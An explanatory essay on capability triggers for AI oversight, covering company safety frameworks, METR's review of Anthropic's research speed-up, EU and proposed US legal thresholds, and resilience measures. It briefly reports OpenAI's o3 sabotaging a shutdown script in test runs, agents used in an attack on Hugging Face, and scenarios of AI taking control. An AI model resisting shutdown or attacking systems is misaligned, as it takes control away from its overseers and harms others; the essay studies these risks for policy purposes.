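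The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of capability. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. One with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, and needs safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind's framework, as of September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" and tests models against lower "alert thresholds", so that the company has some time to respond before a model reaches a critical level. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

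The three companies define their triggers for AI research quite differently:

| Developer | Trigger | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | The company observes or expects AI to improve twice as fast, plausibly because of AI; or a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: the model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | High: strong security. Critical: halt development until safeguards are adequate |
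| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past; or a model could do all the work of any AI research team at Google at similar cost | Stronger security and a safety review, including before large-scale internal use |

DeepMind's first condition requires a speed-up that has already happened, whereas Anthropic can act on one that it expects.

A company can use triggers without a clear test result if it acts whenever it can't rule out that a model has met one. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 before it had established whether the model had crossed the biological threshold. OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer.

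The main weakness of these frameworks is that each company writes its own triggers, decides whether it has met them, and can change them. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary and issued five versions of it between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the changes were improvements. For example, version 3.0 described AI compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic found that readers could take this to mean either doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

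### How Anthropic met its threshold

On 26 October 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it might "imminently meet" its threshold for AI research. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces these changes through the three filings.

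The day before the last filing, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the assessment covers a single model while the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, and had interviewed about fifteen employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

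- Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including other developers' models gave 1.4.
- METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

The threshold is 2, so these benchmark results can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that an unusually slow period before late 2025 could make the later speed-up look larger than it was. If the earlier pace had been 20% faster, the same recent progress would have given a ratio of about 1.6. Most of the METR team thought the true figure was around 2, partly because of evidence they could not publish.

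METR criticised Anthropic's August risk report over a similarly close call. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private numbers that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

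In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. So the dispute was mainly about how close to the threshold Anthropic should have told the public it was.

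METR (2026) had raised a related problem in the spring, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. The contents page of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" for automating AI research.

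### What readers could not check

The evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment included estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. Such gaps matter more for an expected speed-up than for an observed one, because outsiders can check some benchmark scores themselves but can't see the forecasts on which the company partly based its November decision. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify the future models, or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them or when.

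Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The wish to avoid helping rivals is a legitimate reason to withhold the details from the public, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a government. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.) He also asks why METR's report surprised so many people, since employees with access to the secret information had been warning for some time that progress was very fast.

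There is a good case for letting a company act on what it expects, because measuring a trend takes time. If progress has doubled in speed, a developer that waits a year to be sure will have made two years' worth of progress at the old rate. But a threshold based on expectation also gives the company more freedom to decide when it has crossed that threshold. Anthropic's incentives are also unclear. Announcing that it had met a danger threshold could bring stricter regulation, but could also appeal to investors who want fast progress.

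The response so far has been modest. The company is "evaluating the implications" and has promised further reports. Its policy calls for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models. The company also plans security research and systematic alignment tests. It makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone.

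None of this requires Anthropic to slow down. On 12 September, a month into METR's investigation, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace of improvement (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

### Why a doubling may be a late sign

Researchers may have to work much more than twice as fast before AI progress doubles in speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model. AI improves because developers use more computing power for training and because they find better algorithms. Suppose algorithms account for a share a of normal progress, and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate. To double progress overall, algorithms have to improve faster by a factor of

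1 + 1/a

That is 3 if algorithms account for half of progress, and 2.5 if they account for two thirds. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' work. If both matter equally and the growth of computing power doesn't change, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the amount of work:

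speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in researchers' work)

The work therefore has to go between 4 (2²) and 9 (3²) times faster. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate is about 10 times. Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very loose evidence because they voted with emoji and were judging their own productivity.

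The same model shows why Anthropic had to clarify what it meant by "doubling". If AI doubled only the speed of researchers' work, algorithms would improve 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress would speed up by just 21% to 28%. A trigger based on researchers' productivity could therefore give much earlier warning than one based on overall progress, but productivity would be harder to measure because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

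Four days before Anthropic announced that it had crossed its threshold, Cotra thought it already had. She notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in that time. But Anthropic redacted much of the analysis of bottlenecks, and Cotra's model depends on the assumption that researchers and computing power matter equally.

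### OpenAI's intern and Google DeepMind's steady trend

OpenAI set itself a goal instead of a warning threshold. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had achieved an "automated research intern". Two months later, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported that in October OpenAI's agents had completed without help an estimated 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

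An intern is less capable than the mid-career engineer in OpenAI's framework, so reaching the goal doesn't by itself mean the company has met its own "High" trigger. The results also measure something different from METR's. An agent could complete every small task a researcher gave it without speeding up progress much, if choosing the right experiments and waiting for computing power took most of the time.

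In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of abilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. Weeks later, its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the situation changed quickly or he used the term loosely.

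AI writes most of the code at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic, yet one reported no speed-up and the other reported a doubling in speed. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor trigger for government action. The results may differ because the companies use AI differently, but the companies also measured progress with different indexes. To compare developers, a government would need them all to report the same measurements over the same period.

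### Choosing canaries

Miners once took canaries underground because the birds collapsed from poisonous gas before people did. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed looking for similar early signs of important developments in AI. Oren Etzioni, then head of a large AI institute, had suggested some the year before, including fully self-driving cars. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted a systematic way to choose them:

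1. Decide which development to watch for, such as AI that can manipulate elections or AI with roughly human-level abilities.
2. Ask experts from different fields which milestones AI would have to reach first.
3. Draw a map with arrows from each milestone to the others that it would make possible.
4. Choose as canaries the milestones with the most arrows leading out of them.

A milestone with many outgoing arrows is useful to watch because reaching it could soon make several other abilities possible. One canary on the map for human-level AI was flexible memory, which would help a system learn new concepts and apply them elsewhere. That still looks sensible, because *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories. Someone watching this canary would pay more attention to a modest improvement in memory than to another mathematical proof.

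However, the method depends on the experts' map being right. If AI can reach the final ability by a route missing from the map, the canary may give no warning. Experts may also disagree about whether AI has reached a milestone. Greg Brockman, for instance, accepts written notes as memory, while others want a model whose network keeps learning.

Later proposals mostly rely on signs from inside AI companies. In its review of the February risk report, METR asked Anthropic for indicators that would give earlier notice than the company's staff survey. One candidate is the share of research that AI leads. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate, based on its own models' ratings, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, projects from the company's data that Claude will be leading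 its internal research by mid-2027.

Another useful indicator is the date when a model becomes available to most of a company's employees. As Brinsa explains, this puts models that the company never releases on the same timeline as public ones. The date would be easy to report and would partly solve the problem of unreleased models, though it would not show how capable they were.

Every indicator becomes less reliable once a lot depends on it, because companies may try to influence the result. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Watching several unrelated indicators helps, but combining them into one answer is still difficult.

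### Triggers in law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. A law can require this of all developers, including those that would not commit to it in a company framework.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. The developer then has to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

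A common rule of thumb for the computing power is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

where tokens are words or parts of words. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold.

The advantage of this trigger is that developers can calculate it before training, without deciding what intelligence is, but it doesn't track ability closely. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could have matched Llama 3.1 with less than 10²⁵ operations about 15 months later. The trigger also misses improvements made after training, such as the harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

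The threshold also catches many models that are no longer remarkable. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. The law allows for both kinds of error, because the Commission can designate smaller models as risky and a developer can argue that a larger one isn't. The threshold is a reasonably good way to decide which models deserve a closer look, but it would be a bad test for general AI.

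The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026, relies on abilities instead. It hasn't become law, and its full text was not yet available when Axios published *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligent AI, and a pause on advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules.

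The ban has a lower threshold than its name suggests. In their summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is close to many definitions of general AI. Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence, might conclude that the ban would cover models people use every day. Reason made a similar complaint in November in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*

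The bill would also ban AI with certain "precursor" traits, so that the law would apply before anyone built superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that it would prohibit systems able to subvert commands to shut down. A regulator could test for this more easily than for superhuman intelligence, and the test would apply to models that a company kept for its own use. But the ban might cover many existing systems. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 test runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. A ban on every system *able* to do this could include almost any agent with enough access to its own computer, while a ban on only those that *tend* to do it could miss a model that behaved well during tests.

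A trait-based ban could also miss a system that obeyed every shutdown command but helped someone make a biological weapon. The American bill would ban a system outright, whereas the European threshold leads to tests and paperwork, so by the earlier calculation the bill's more severe response needs a much more reliable trigger. In November, according to Reason, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Lawmakers would still have to specify how much AI could help with AI research before it counted as recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents already do nearly half the short research tasks that people give them.

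### Preparing without a threshold

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan propose measures that don't depend on recognising general AI. They urge governments to reform institutions, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

One way to prepare is to build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggested doing this by requiring companies to report incidents, protecting whistleblowers, building technical expertise in government, and helping defenders use AI to find weaknesses in software. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, involved more than a thousand OpenAI agents, according to Axios. Better security at either company could have limited the damage, whether or not anyone thought the agents were general AI.

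Such measures are also useful if general AI never arrives, because human criminals attack hospitals and software companies too. Suppose the preparation in the first example still costs 1, but brings benefits worth 0.6 whether or not general AI arrives. Its net cost is then 0.4, and the break-even probability falls from 5% to 2%. Governments and developers are also less likely to prepare for the wrong danger if their measures work against many.

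One objection to relying on resilience is that it takes years to build, because institutional reform depends on legislation, budgets and hiring. It would come too late if Cotra's naive extrapolation turned out to be right. The usual reply is that AI will spread slowly through society, but that helps less if the danger comes from models inside a laboratory, which can do harm without spreading. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but that isn't evidence that they are wrong.

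A more serious problem is that resilience assumes people will survive the first harm and still be able to respond. A hospital can restore its records from a backup after a cyberattack, but nobody could recover that way from an AI system that had taken control of the government or killed most people. Anyone who takes those dangers seriously will also want triggers that can stop development, even imperfect ones.

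Building resilience doesn't settle when a government should spend more, either. Better software security and incident reporting are worth paying for now on almost any forecast. But closing a data centre or banning a model is too costly to be a routine precaution, so officials would still have to decide how much evidence would justify these steps.
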